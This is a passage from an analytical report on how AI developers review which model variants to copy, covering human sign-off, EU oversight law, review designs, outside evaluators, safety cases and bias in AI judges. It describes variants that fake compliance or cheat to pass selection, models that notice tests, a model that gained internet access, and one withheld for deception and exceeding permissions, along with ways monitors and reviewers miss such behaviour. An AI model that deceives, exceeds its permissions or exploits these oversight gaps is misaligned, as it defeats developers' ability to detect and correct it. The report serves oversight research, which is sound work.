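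For the test to cover the effects of retraining and any change in what the selecting AI recommends, the developer can start two lines from the same 10,000 variants in an isolated environment. One line follows the reviewer's answers and the other approves everything. Both go through the same cycle of selection and retraining for several months. The selecting AI in each line learns only from that line's decisions and gets no information about which line it is in.

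Luck in which variants survive would also separate the two lines, typically by about 0.22 standard deviations after 12 months. A perfect reviewer who rejected 15 variants a month would move the average by 0.84, which would stand out. A reviewer whose judgement had a correlation of 0.5 with the disposition would move it by 0.42, so the developer would need several pairs of lines to be confident of the effect (author's calculations, assuming that every shift carries over in full). The comparison is expensive, though less so with smaller models, and it is the only one of these tests that measures how the sign-off affects later generations.

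### What the law asks of human involvement

Legal standards for human review mainly protect the people a system makes decisions about. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A decision can still fall under this rule when a person signs off on it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) gives the example of a decision that someone merely rubber-stamps.

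The EU's highest court went further in the SCHUFA case, which concerned credit scores. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) interpret the ruling's criterion as whether the final decision was decisively based on the automated one, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. Of the tests described here, the blind second decision comes closest to showing whether it was.

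Whether a sign-off meets the legal standard and whether it changes what gets selected are separate questions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* considers each decision separately. In its example, a hiring manager weighs one candidate's application properly but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score, and only the first candidate has had meaningful human involvement. By that standard, a reviewer who examined 25 variants and approved 475 unread would fail on the 475, even if examining the 25 had removed every dangerous variant. A reviewer who considered all 500 independently could meet the standard without changing any outcome.

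Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists the abilities this involves, including monitoring for anomalies, staying alert to automation bias, and overriding or disregarding the output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The Act's high-risk categories cover products under safety law and uses such as education and credit scoring, so a system that only chooses among AI models would normally fall outside them.

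Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so telling overseers about automation bias shouldn't be enough. They also say a violation would be hard to prove, because a single decision rarely shows bias and often nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been. Planted cases address both problems for the defects they cover by providing repeated decisions with known answers. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight scheme could be the gold standard, but expect lawmakers to be reluctant to require something so costly.

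The European Data Protection Supervisor's report comes closest to the idea of effective approval, although it says it offers no legal interpretation. It defines effective oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Effective approval, as used here, also includes a sign-off that makes dispositions worse. The report lists 12 mistaken assumptions about human oversight, including that explanations improve oversight by operators and that operators have the authority to decide. In Poland, for example, employment advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. A planted-case test under those managers would have recorded low catch rates even if advisers recognised the errors.

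None of these standards was written for choices among models. They also leave open whether rules for frontier developers, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or US state laws, set a standard for approving those choices.

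## Review designs and the evidence for them

A developer that finds its sign-off has no effect can change what the reviewer decides or how they decide it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own attention, and the motivation to do the job properly. The hypothetical reviewer lacks power and knowledge most, because 15 rejections can barely change a common disposition and the file may contain nothing that distinguishes a dangerous variant.

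The first five designs in the table change what the reviewer decides, and the last four change how the reviewer decides it. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on a process that selects among AI models.

| Design | Problem it addresses | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the scoring rule | The veto comes after nearly all the selection | Proposal, with indirect experimental support |
| Cap the shortlist | Too little time per variant | Proposal, with observational support |
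| Refuse until evidence arrives | Approval without information | In use, effect on dispositions unmeasured |
| Add random candidates | The reviewer sees only favourable verdicts | Proposal |
| Hidden disposition tests | Variants adapt to the known tests | Partial, from one experiment and a simulation |
| Answer before the recommendation | Automation bias | Experiments on other tasks, mixed results |
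| Planted cases with feedback | Bad variants are rare | Experiments on image search |
| Two independent reviewers | One person's lapses | Use in medical screening |
| Outside evaluators | The reviewer works for the developer | In use, with case reports only |

### Signing the scoring rule

A reviewer who approves the scoring rule acts before the AI makes its strict selection, so one good decision can change dispositions more than any 15 rejections made afterward.

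The developer can check what a rule would reward before using it, by applying it to an archive of old variants whose dispositions people have measured by other means. The reviewer then looks at which variants the rule would have kept. An archive of about 200 variants gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between the rule's scores and a disposition. Measuring them at four hours each would take this reviewer eight months, though the archive can be reused for later rules. The same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.034 would require about 6,800 variants and more than 22 years (author's calculations, at the usual 5 percent significance level). A trial run can therefore expose a rule that strongly favours a bad disposition, but probably not one that favours it slightly every month.

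The experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this design indirectly, because improvements didn't generalise when the rule used only one benchmark. It didn't test whether people can recognise a bad rule in advance. Claude Code users reject plans more often than single commands (39 percent versus 3 percent), but that may reflect personal preference.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises OpenAI's proposals for reinforcement learning, which also focus on what training rewards. Agents and people would check the training data, and graders would penalise attempts to exploit a test. The proposals would hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that models don't learn to evade the monitors that read it.

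If a reviewer approves a rule carelessly, all 10,000 variants are affected. The approval also becomes outdated, because the archive can't contain dispositions that first appear later, so the developer would have to repeat the trial with recent variants and let each approval expire.

### Matching the shortlist to the reviewer's time

The reviewer has time for 25 full examinations a month, so the developer could cap the shortlist at 25. But if the selecting AI filled it with the 25 top-scoring variants, the selection problem would get worse. The AI would keep the top 0.25 percent instead of the top 5 percent, which raises selection intensity from 2.06 to 3.10. Selection for any disposition that correlates with the score would then be about 50 percent stronger. The developer could avoid this by drawing the 25 at random from the top 500, or by creating only 500 candidates and keeping the top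 25 (author's calculations).

If the developer still needs the same total number of copies, each surviving variant has to supply 20 times as many as before. One dangerous variant that gets past the reviewer would then make up 4 percent of the next generation. The alternative is to keep the shortlist at 500 and employ 20 reviewers.

The evidence for capping the number of items is observational. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, each person seemed to have a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, but nobody there tried a cap. In the workshops run by Faas and colleagues, people had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's particular weaknesses or focus on borderline cases. The workshops collected experiences and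 opinions, so they don't show which approach catches more errors.

### Which 25 variants to examine

If the shortlist stays at 500, the developer has to decide which 25 variants get a full examination. Choosing them at random keeps the selecting AI from influencing which ones the reviewer examines, and it gives a fair estimate of how common a defect is.

Suppose 1 percent of recommended variants carry a dangerous disposition and a full examination always detects it. Reviewers who examine 25 randomly chosen variants a month then have a 22 percent chance of finding at least one dangerous variant in a given month and a 95 percent chance over a year. If examinations detect only 60 percent of dangerous variants, these chances fall to 14 and 84 percent (author's calculations).

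The reviewer takes four and a half months on average to find the first dangerous variant. By then the developer has copied about 17 others from earlier shortlists, and the current shortlist contains four or five more that the reviewer hasn't examined. Over a year, about 60 dangerous variants reach the shortlist. The reviewer finds three of them, and the other 57 go on to the next generation (author's calculations). The reviewer therefore has a 95 percent chance of learning that there is a problem, but only a 5 percent chance of stopping any particular dangerous variant.

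Discovering a problem is much more useful if the developer can trace what it approved earlier. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI proposes that developers should be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, including to generate data or grade other models, so they can undo its influence. The hypothetical developer could also hold approved variants for a few months before copying them, but this would slow every generation.

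OpenAI audits at random in a related setting. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company randomly selects 5 percent of the agent activity that passes its first automated screen and sends it for further review. The same share of 500 variants would be 25.

The developer could also choose which variants to examine based on risk. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose matching the form of human oversight to the level of risk, though they haven't measured the effect. In selection, the risk depends partly on how many copies a variant will get. If 25 of the 500 variants receive half of all copies, examining those 25 covers half of the next generation, while examining 25 at random would cover 5 percent on average (author's calculation). Borderline variants are also worth examining, because a variant that needed to cheat to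 reach the shortlist, like variant B, will often score just above the cut-off. But the developer would still need to examine some variants at random to learn what the rest are like.

### Refusal until the evidence arrives

Under refusal by default, a variant is rejected unless the reviewer approves it, and whoever proposes it has to supply evidence specified in advance. This moves most of the work from the reviewer to the proposer. The reviewer can check all 500 variants if the evidence for each takes 12 minutes, but if it takes half an hour, 300 are rejected because time runs out (author's calculation). The evidence must therefore be easy to verify, as in Aghion and Tirole's version of conditional approval.

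OpenAI has applied this principle since August 2026. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale and validated its safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a similar rule for alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries. OpenAI expects its teams to pause the affected activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

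OpenAI reported that the stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing used for the inference it covers. In September, after a model in training gained limited internet access, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's experience shows that a developer can operate such rules, but it doesn't show how they change the dispositions of later models.

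When variants need a certain piece of evidence to survive, selection favours those that produce it, even if they fake it. The design also makes refusals more frequent, so the developer needs to keep last month's models in service as an acceptable fallback.

### Candidates the AI dropped

The developer could pick variants at random from the 9,500 that the selecting AI dropped and add them to the review queue without identifying them to the reviewer. The reviewer could then no longer assume that the AI had recommended every variant in the queue.

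The dropped variants also serve as a comparison group. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between the AI's score and some disposition, people would need to measure about 85 shortlisted and 85 dropped variants. That would take the hypothetical reviewer nearly seven months, slightly less than it would take to build the archive for a trial run (author's calculations).

Keeping some of the random candidates also weakens the AI's selection. Giving random candidates 50 of the 500 places lowers the selection intensity from 2.06 to 1.89. The developer loses about 9 percent of the improvement in quality, and any unwanted shift in dispositions shrinks by the same proportion (author's calculations), even if the reviewer can't recognise any bad variants.

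The arithmetic is reliable, but no one appears to have tried the design on AI models. The comparison isn't blind if test scores in the file reveal which variants the AI dropped, so the reviewer would have to judge from the logs without the scores. Filling places at random can also let in variants with defects that the AI's checks would have kept out, so variants chosen this way need a full examination before anyone copies them.

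### Tests the selecting AI never sees

A separate team can keep a set of disposition tests secret and run them on the shortlist after the AI has chosen it. A variant that made the shortlist by fitting the AI's tests has no special advantage on the hidden ones. Chen and colleagues used held-out benchmarks this way in their experiment to check training methods, and the best methods passed.

Hidden tests become less effective when the developer uses them to reject variants. Suppose four of the five dangerous variants on a shortlist fail the hidden test and the fifth passes. The reviewer rejects the four, and the fifth leaves descendants that also pass. The next time the developer runs the same test on those descendants, it may catch none of the dangerous ones. The developer therefore needs a supply of new tests, and should reserve some for measuring dispositions and never use them to reject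 variants. In Eicher's simulation, too, changing the test helped when the evaluator also improved.

The developer must also decide whether the selecting AI learns about the rejections. If it does, its recommendations can improve, but over time it may work out what the hidden test measures. If it doesn't, the test stays hidden, but the AI keeps recommending the same kinds of bad variants.

A variant may recognise a hidden test. OpenAI's proposals would have developers track how often models notice they are being tested, and set a rate at which this blocks further training. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that test results apply outside the test setting.

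### Answering before seeing the recommendation

A reviewer who records their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation has an independent opinion to compare with it. Experiments support this as a remedy for automation bias. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before they follow an AI's advice, including having them decide first. With 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, which suggests that reviewers would drop them if they could.

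Answering first also has a drawback. The clinicians in the studies analysed by Campagner and colleagues did so, and they often ignored correct advice. A reviewer with a veto who had the same habit would mistakenly reject more of the AI's decisions.

The queue also has to include variants that the AI dropped, as with a blind second decision. If these make up half the queue, the reviewer spends half their time on variants that the developer wasn't going to keep.

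A reviewer who answers before seeing the AI's output also needs other evidence to judge from. A clinician can read a scan without the AI's advice, but a reviewer whose file contains only a score and a rationale has nothing to assess when the developer hides them. The reviewer therefore needs access to the logs and time to read them before answering.

### Planted cases and rare targets

People overlook rare things more often than common ones, even when they are looking for both equally. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects. Volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the pictures did. Later work found this low-prevalence effect in newly trained airport screeners too.

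In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity changed the volunteers' threshold for reporting a target but not their ability to recognise one. Several attempts to correct the threshold failed, but short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback succeeded. The volunteers kept the better threshold when they returned to rare targets without feedback.

A developer could give its reviewer similar sessions with planted variants, or scatter the variants through the queue as airports do with fictional threats. Either way, it could reveal the answer after each decision. Feedback may be the larger benefit, because the reviewer otherwise rarely learns that an approval was wrong. The experiments support separate practice sessions more directly than scattered cases.

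If the effect carries over to models, practice would help some reviewers much more than others. In the earlier table, two reviewers each caught 15 percent of bad variants. The one with a sensitivity of 2.05 could catch 57 percent while wrongly rejecting 3 percent of good variants. The one with a sensitivity of 0.84 could catch 50 percent only by wrongly rejecting 20 percent of good variants, or about 99 a month (author's calculation).

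Airport software can add a fictional weapon to an image with almost no work, but a developer would need 40 hours a month to confirm the dispositions of ten planted variants, at four hours each (author's calculation).

The analogy with X-ray images is also weak because a weapon in a bag usually leaves a visible shape, while a disposition may leave no trace in the file. If there is no trace, practice can't teach reviewers to detect it. Feedback could do harm if reviewers learn to recognise side effects of planting, such as slight differences in writing that a planted variant might show because of its extra training. Including control variants with the same amount of harmless training would expose this.

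### Two independent reviewers

Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, because one may notice what the other missed. If two people review each AI variant and either can reject it, they catch more bad variants than one reviewer would, but they also reject more good ones.

Suppose two reviewers each catch 15 percent of bad variants and wrongly reject 3 percent of good ones. If either can reject a variant and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 28 percent and wrongly reject 5.9 percent. One reviewer alone could catch 24 percent at that same false rejection rate by rejecting more readily. The second reviewer's additional 100 hours a month therefore add only about 4 percentage points to the catch rate (author's calculations, assuming equal-width bell curves for good and bad variants).

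Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem either. If each reviewer had the 13.6 percent catch rate of Anthropic's testers, it would take 14 independent reviewers to catch 87 percent of dangerous variants. If each also wrongly rejected 3 percent of the good variants, together they would reject about 35 percent of them (author's calculations).

Real reviewers also share blind spots, because they read the same file. If the logs contain no sign of a disposition, a second person reading them won't detect it either. It is better to give the second reviewer different evidence, such as the hidden test results, while the first reads the logs. Each should answer before learning what the other decided, or the first answer becomes another recommendation to follow, in addition to the AI's.

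### Evaluators from outside the developer

All these reviewers work for the developer. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote Green's 2022 argument that people can't perform the oversight policies expect of them, and that institutional oversight should replace human oversight as the central mechanism. An evaluator from another organisation has less to lose from a missed release date and may have more time.

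On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same, with "employee-like access" to internal systems. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord that includes working with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the accord and the earlier promises are all voluntary.

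Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

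On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had also brought in six people from METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it considers them excessive. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels, while those at the lowest need Anthropic's permission to publish. METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows that a right to publish doesn't guarantee that readers can see the most informative evidence.

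OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table follows the newsletter thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
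| Transluce | Quality and coverage of the alignment tests | Six weeks, no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Two parts of this directly concern selection. Apollo's assessment will include the claim that training did not reward models for subversion, which concerns what the process favours. A second engagement with Transluce, planned for early 2027, would cover how test results inform release decisions. But according to the newsletter, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

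ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that evaluators receive some of the resources its researchers use, including source code and training data. Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that nobody can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two evaluators seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

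Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but earlier agreements show that the concern is reasonable. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's (2026) post on its June evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

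Outside evaluators can find flaws that insiders missed, but nobody has measured how often they do. In a pilot at OpenAI during July and August, METR and Redwood Research found flaws in the company's monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed them, but CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

Outside reviewers can also have too much material to examine. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. At the hypothetical developer, six evaluators each working 100 hours a month could fully examine 150 of the 500 variants (author's calculation). They would do better to examine the scoring rule and a random sample of the variants.

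These evaluators inspect and report, but the developer still decides what to train and release. In terms of the four conditions for effective oversight, they have more knowledge and independence than an employee but less power to intervene. Unless the developer acts on their findings, their work doesn't change which dispositions spread.

### Safety cases and the power to refuse

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of an activity is acceptably low. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Full safety cases remain an "aspirational north star", because OpenAI doubts that arguments about AI models can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

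Several senior people would review each case, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them could veto the run. Their performance reviews would take the safety case and the response to incidents into account, giving those who sign a personal stake in the outcome that the hypothetical reviewer lacks. But they would all read the same document and face the same release schedule, so their vetoes would not be fully independent. The guidelines also ask for written dissents and audits, which could bring in evidence that the case left out.

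Approving a safety case covers a whole training run, so it is more like approving the scoring rule than judging individual variants. OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover internal or external deployment.

By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases. A model now needs a safety review before it advances from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements slow releases.

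OpenAI has withheld at least one model on this kind of evidence. The newsletter thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to exceed its permissions. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base model. Withholding Astra therefore blocks whatever its final training added, but later models can still inherit any disposition already in the base model.

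OpenAI's board-level safety committee has formally requested delays to models twice and met no resistance, according to court testimony cited by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with the company's restructuring. The public doesn't know when or why the committee made the requests, so it can't tell whether the delays changed the models or only their release dates.

A safety case can also look complete and still be wrong. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report identified the weak survey and also found that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic had already accepted the argument when METR, an outside reviewer, noticed the omission.

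On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a wider proposal from OpenAI's leaders that would require every company to prove its safeguards are adequate each time its models are about to pass a set level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor how the models work. The proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

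## Whether a second AI can do the checking

Most designs that rely on human reviewers require more time than the reviewers have, which gives developers a reason to try an AI reviewer. One AI system would check the variants another recommends, either instead of the human reviewer or before the human sees them.

### The case for an AI reviewer

The best evidence comes from the permission-prompt study in which human testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it let through. Also blocking the commands that the testers refused would have raised the classifier's catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent (author's calculation).

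Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker because users weren't randomly assigned to either mode and an AI model graded the harm.

If an AI reviewer did as well on model variants, it would stop all 5 dangerous ones on the hypothetical shortlist in 56 percent of months (author's calculation, assuming each catch is independent of the others). It could also read all the logs, while a person can properly examine only 25 variants a month.

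### What the comparison doesn't cover

A command's danger is usually visible in its text and context. Anthropic's classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. But a disposition may not be visible in the logs. An AI reviewer that read every log would catch variant B, but not variant C, whose logs match those of the honest variant A.

Anthropic's article also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the test. In Lo and Zhao's example, variants that fake compliance overtake compliant ones if rejections are final and the false rejection rate exceeds 5.6 percent. A catch rate of 89 percent therefore isn't enough to determine which type would spread.

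Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. This is good evidence that the improvement generalised, but a fixed set of attacks is an easier test than a population of variants that keeps descending from those that got through.

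Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It doesn't mention choices among models, but a decision about which models to copy is hard to call low-stakes.

### Whether AI judges favour their own work

The main objection to AI reviewers is that they may favour models like themselves. Researchers use the term "judge" for a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs.

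In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles from two datasets. They showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by a person or another model, in both orders. In one test they asked the model which summary was better, and in another they asked which one it had written. All three models tended to prefer their own summaries. GPT-4 recognised its own 73.5 percent of the time.

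When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own work, the models' preference for that work grew in proportion to their ability to recognise it. Swapping the author labels reversed the preference of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one dataset but had no clear effect on the other. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

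A model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated this legitimate preference from harmful bias by using tasks whose answers can be checked, and found that much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on tasks the judge had itself got wrong. Stronger models made fewer such mistakes, but showed more harmful self-preference when they did. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced it.

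Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with quality differently, by comparing judges on the same answer. Eight recent models each answered 620 real questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. The bias for an answer is

average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, ranking its own answers at 1.7 on average while the others ranked them at 4.7. Claude Opus 5's bias was 0.97, close to the maximum possible because the others already ranked its answers at 2.0 on average (average ranks calculated here from the published results).

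The bias appeared even with the authors' names hidden, and showing them reduced it by only about 8 percent. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. Physicians had not finished their review, so the study shows that judges disagree in their own favour, but not how often the favoured answer was medically worse.

Other studies find less of this bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for frontier models to be lenient towards models from their own family. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten models. According to the survey of the field in Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), self-preference in that study vanished on three of four criteria after controls for quality and for the judge's severity. The survey also cites a study of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which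 eight favoured their own work and nine were biased against it. A developer therefore can't assume either way whether its own judge has this bias.

### Relatives, lookalikes and AI-written text

Using a different model as the judge prevents a model from favoring its own answers, but the judge can still favor answers from related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had models from four families judge answers from all four, but never their own. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its related judge than from the others. Controlling for human quality ratings didn't shrink the effect. Controlling for how predictable the text was to the judge removed about 61 percent of it, which suggests that familiarity explains much of the preference, though the researchers don't claim to have shown causation.

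The judges also picked a different winner in 55 percent of pairs when the order of the answers changed. That is a serious flaw in a single verdict. A developer can average it out over many verdicts by randomising the order, but this doesn't remove the judges' preference for related models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended the question to any models that make similar mistakes. Their measure of similarity has the form

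κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Zero means no more agreement than that. Nine judges then marked the answers of 39 models to difficult questions without an answer key.

Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, because good models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for it. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a small Qwen model correct 71 percent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51 versus 41 percent). A plausible reason is that a judge without an answer key relies on its own answer, so it marks a model correct when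 both make the same mistake. The study did not establish the cause.

A third kind of preference is for AI-written text in general. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by an AI. The table shows how often the models chose the description written by GPT-4.

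| Item | AI judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

Only 13 people took part, six for each type of item, so the human figures are rough. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) respond to criticism by pointing out that experts typically write product descriptions and abstracts, so the AI text wasn't competing against careless writing.

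Żatuchin reanalysed these data to see whether each model favoured its own descriptions beyond this shared taste. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points (95 percent interval −0.8 to 4.6), which is not clearly different from zero. Żatuchin, who runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, discloses that the answer matters to its business, but anyone can recompute the result from public data.

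When an AI judge chooses among AI models, a general preference for AI-written text, shared by all judges, matters less than the judge's preference for models related to it. All the candidates write AI text, so the general preference helps them about equally. It would matter more if the judge were choosing between human-written and AI-written training data.

### How a preference becomes selection

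A biased judge of essays distorts a ranking. When the judge decides which models a developer copies, its bias also changes which models appear in the next ranking. If the trait in the Price equation is similarity to the judge, any positive covariance between that similarity and the number of copies made of each model makes the population more similar to the judge.

In paired comparisons, the judges in the study by Awuni and colleagues gave their own family about 55 percent of the support. An unbiased judge would give two equally good families 50 percent each. Suppose a developer's variants are all equally good, half are related to its judge, and each month the judge picks the winners of random pairs. With the same 55 percent preference, the related variants would make up 77 percent of the population after a year (author's calculation).

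Stricter selection raises similarity faster. If similarity has a correlation of only 0.1 with the selecting AI's score, keeping the top 5 percent raises average similarity by 0.21 standard deviations in one month. That is three times the shift that a perfect human reviewer could reverse with 15 rejections (author's calculation). Goel and colleagues measured higher correlations, but they compared models from different developers. Variants of a single base model differ much less in similarity, so the selecting AI may have little to select on.

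Variants that resemble an honest judge may be honest too, so similarity isn't bad in itself. But variants that share the judge's mistakes look better than they are, so faults that the judge can't detect gradually build up in the surviving population. If a developer trains its next judge from the survivors, that judge will miss the same faults.

### What a second checker adds if errors overlap

The usual response is to add another AI checker and reject a variant if either objects. If each misses a share m of dangerous variants and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both miss

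m² + ρm(1 − m)

The table applies this to two checkers and the roughly 60 dangerous variants that reach the hypothetical shortlist in a year. Each checker misses 11 percent, which is the classifier's miss rate on commands.

| Error correlation | Both miss | Dangerous variants passed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 0.7 |
| 0.39 | 5.0% | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 11% | 6.6 |

*Author's calculations.*

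Kohli (2026) measured the correlation of 0.39 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The study gave nine models from seven families 1,000 language questions, each answered by 100 people, and counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of those people. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time.

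With k judges and an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

This panel is equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and 100 such judges would be equivalent to only 2.5 (author's calculation). Better ways of combining the votes barely helped, and the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. Nobody has measured how strongly the judges' errors correlate when they assess dispositions.

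Choosing checkers from different companies helps less than expected. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more on wrong answers when they came from the same developer, but also when they were more accurate. More accurate checkers could therefore each miss fewer variants but overlap more in the ones they miss.

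Anthropic's testers, by contrast, made errors that were nearly independent of the classifier's (a correlation of about 0.09, author's calculation), but they caught so little that they added almost nothing. A second checker is therefore useful only if it is accurate and makes different errors from the first.

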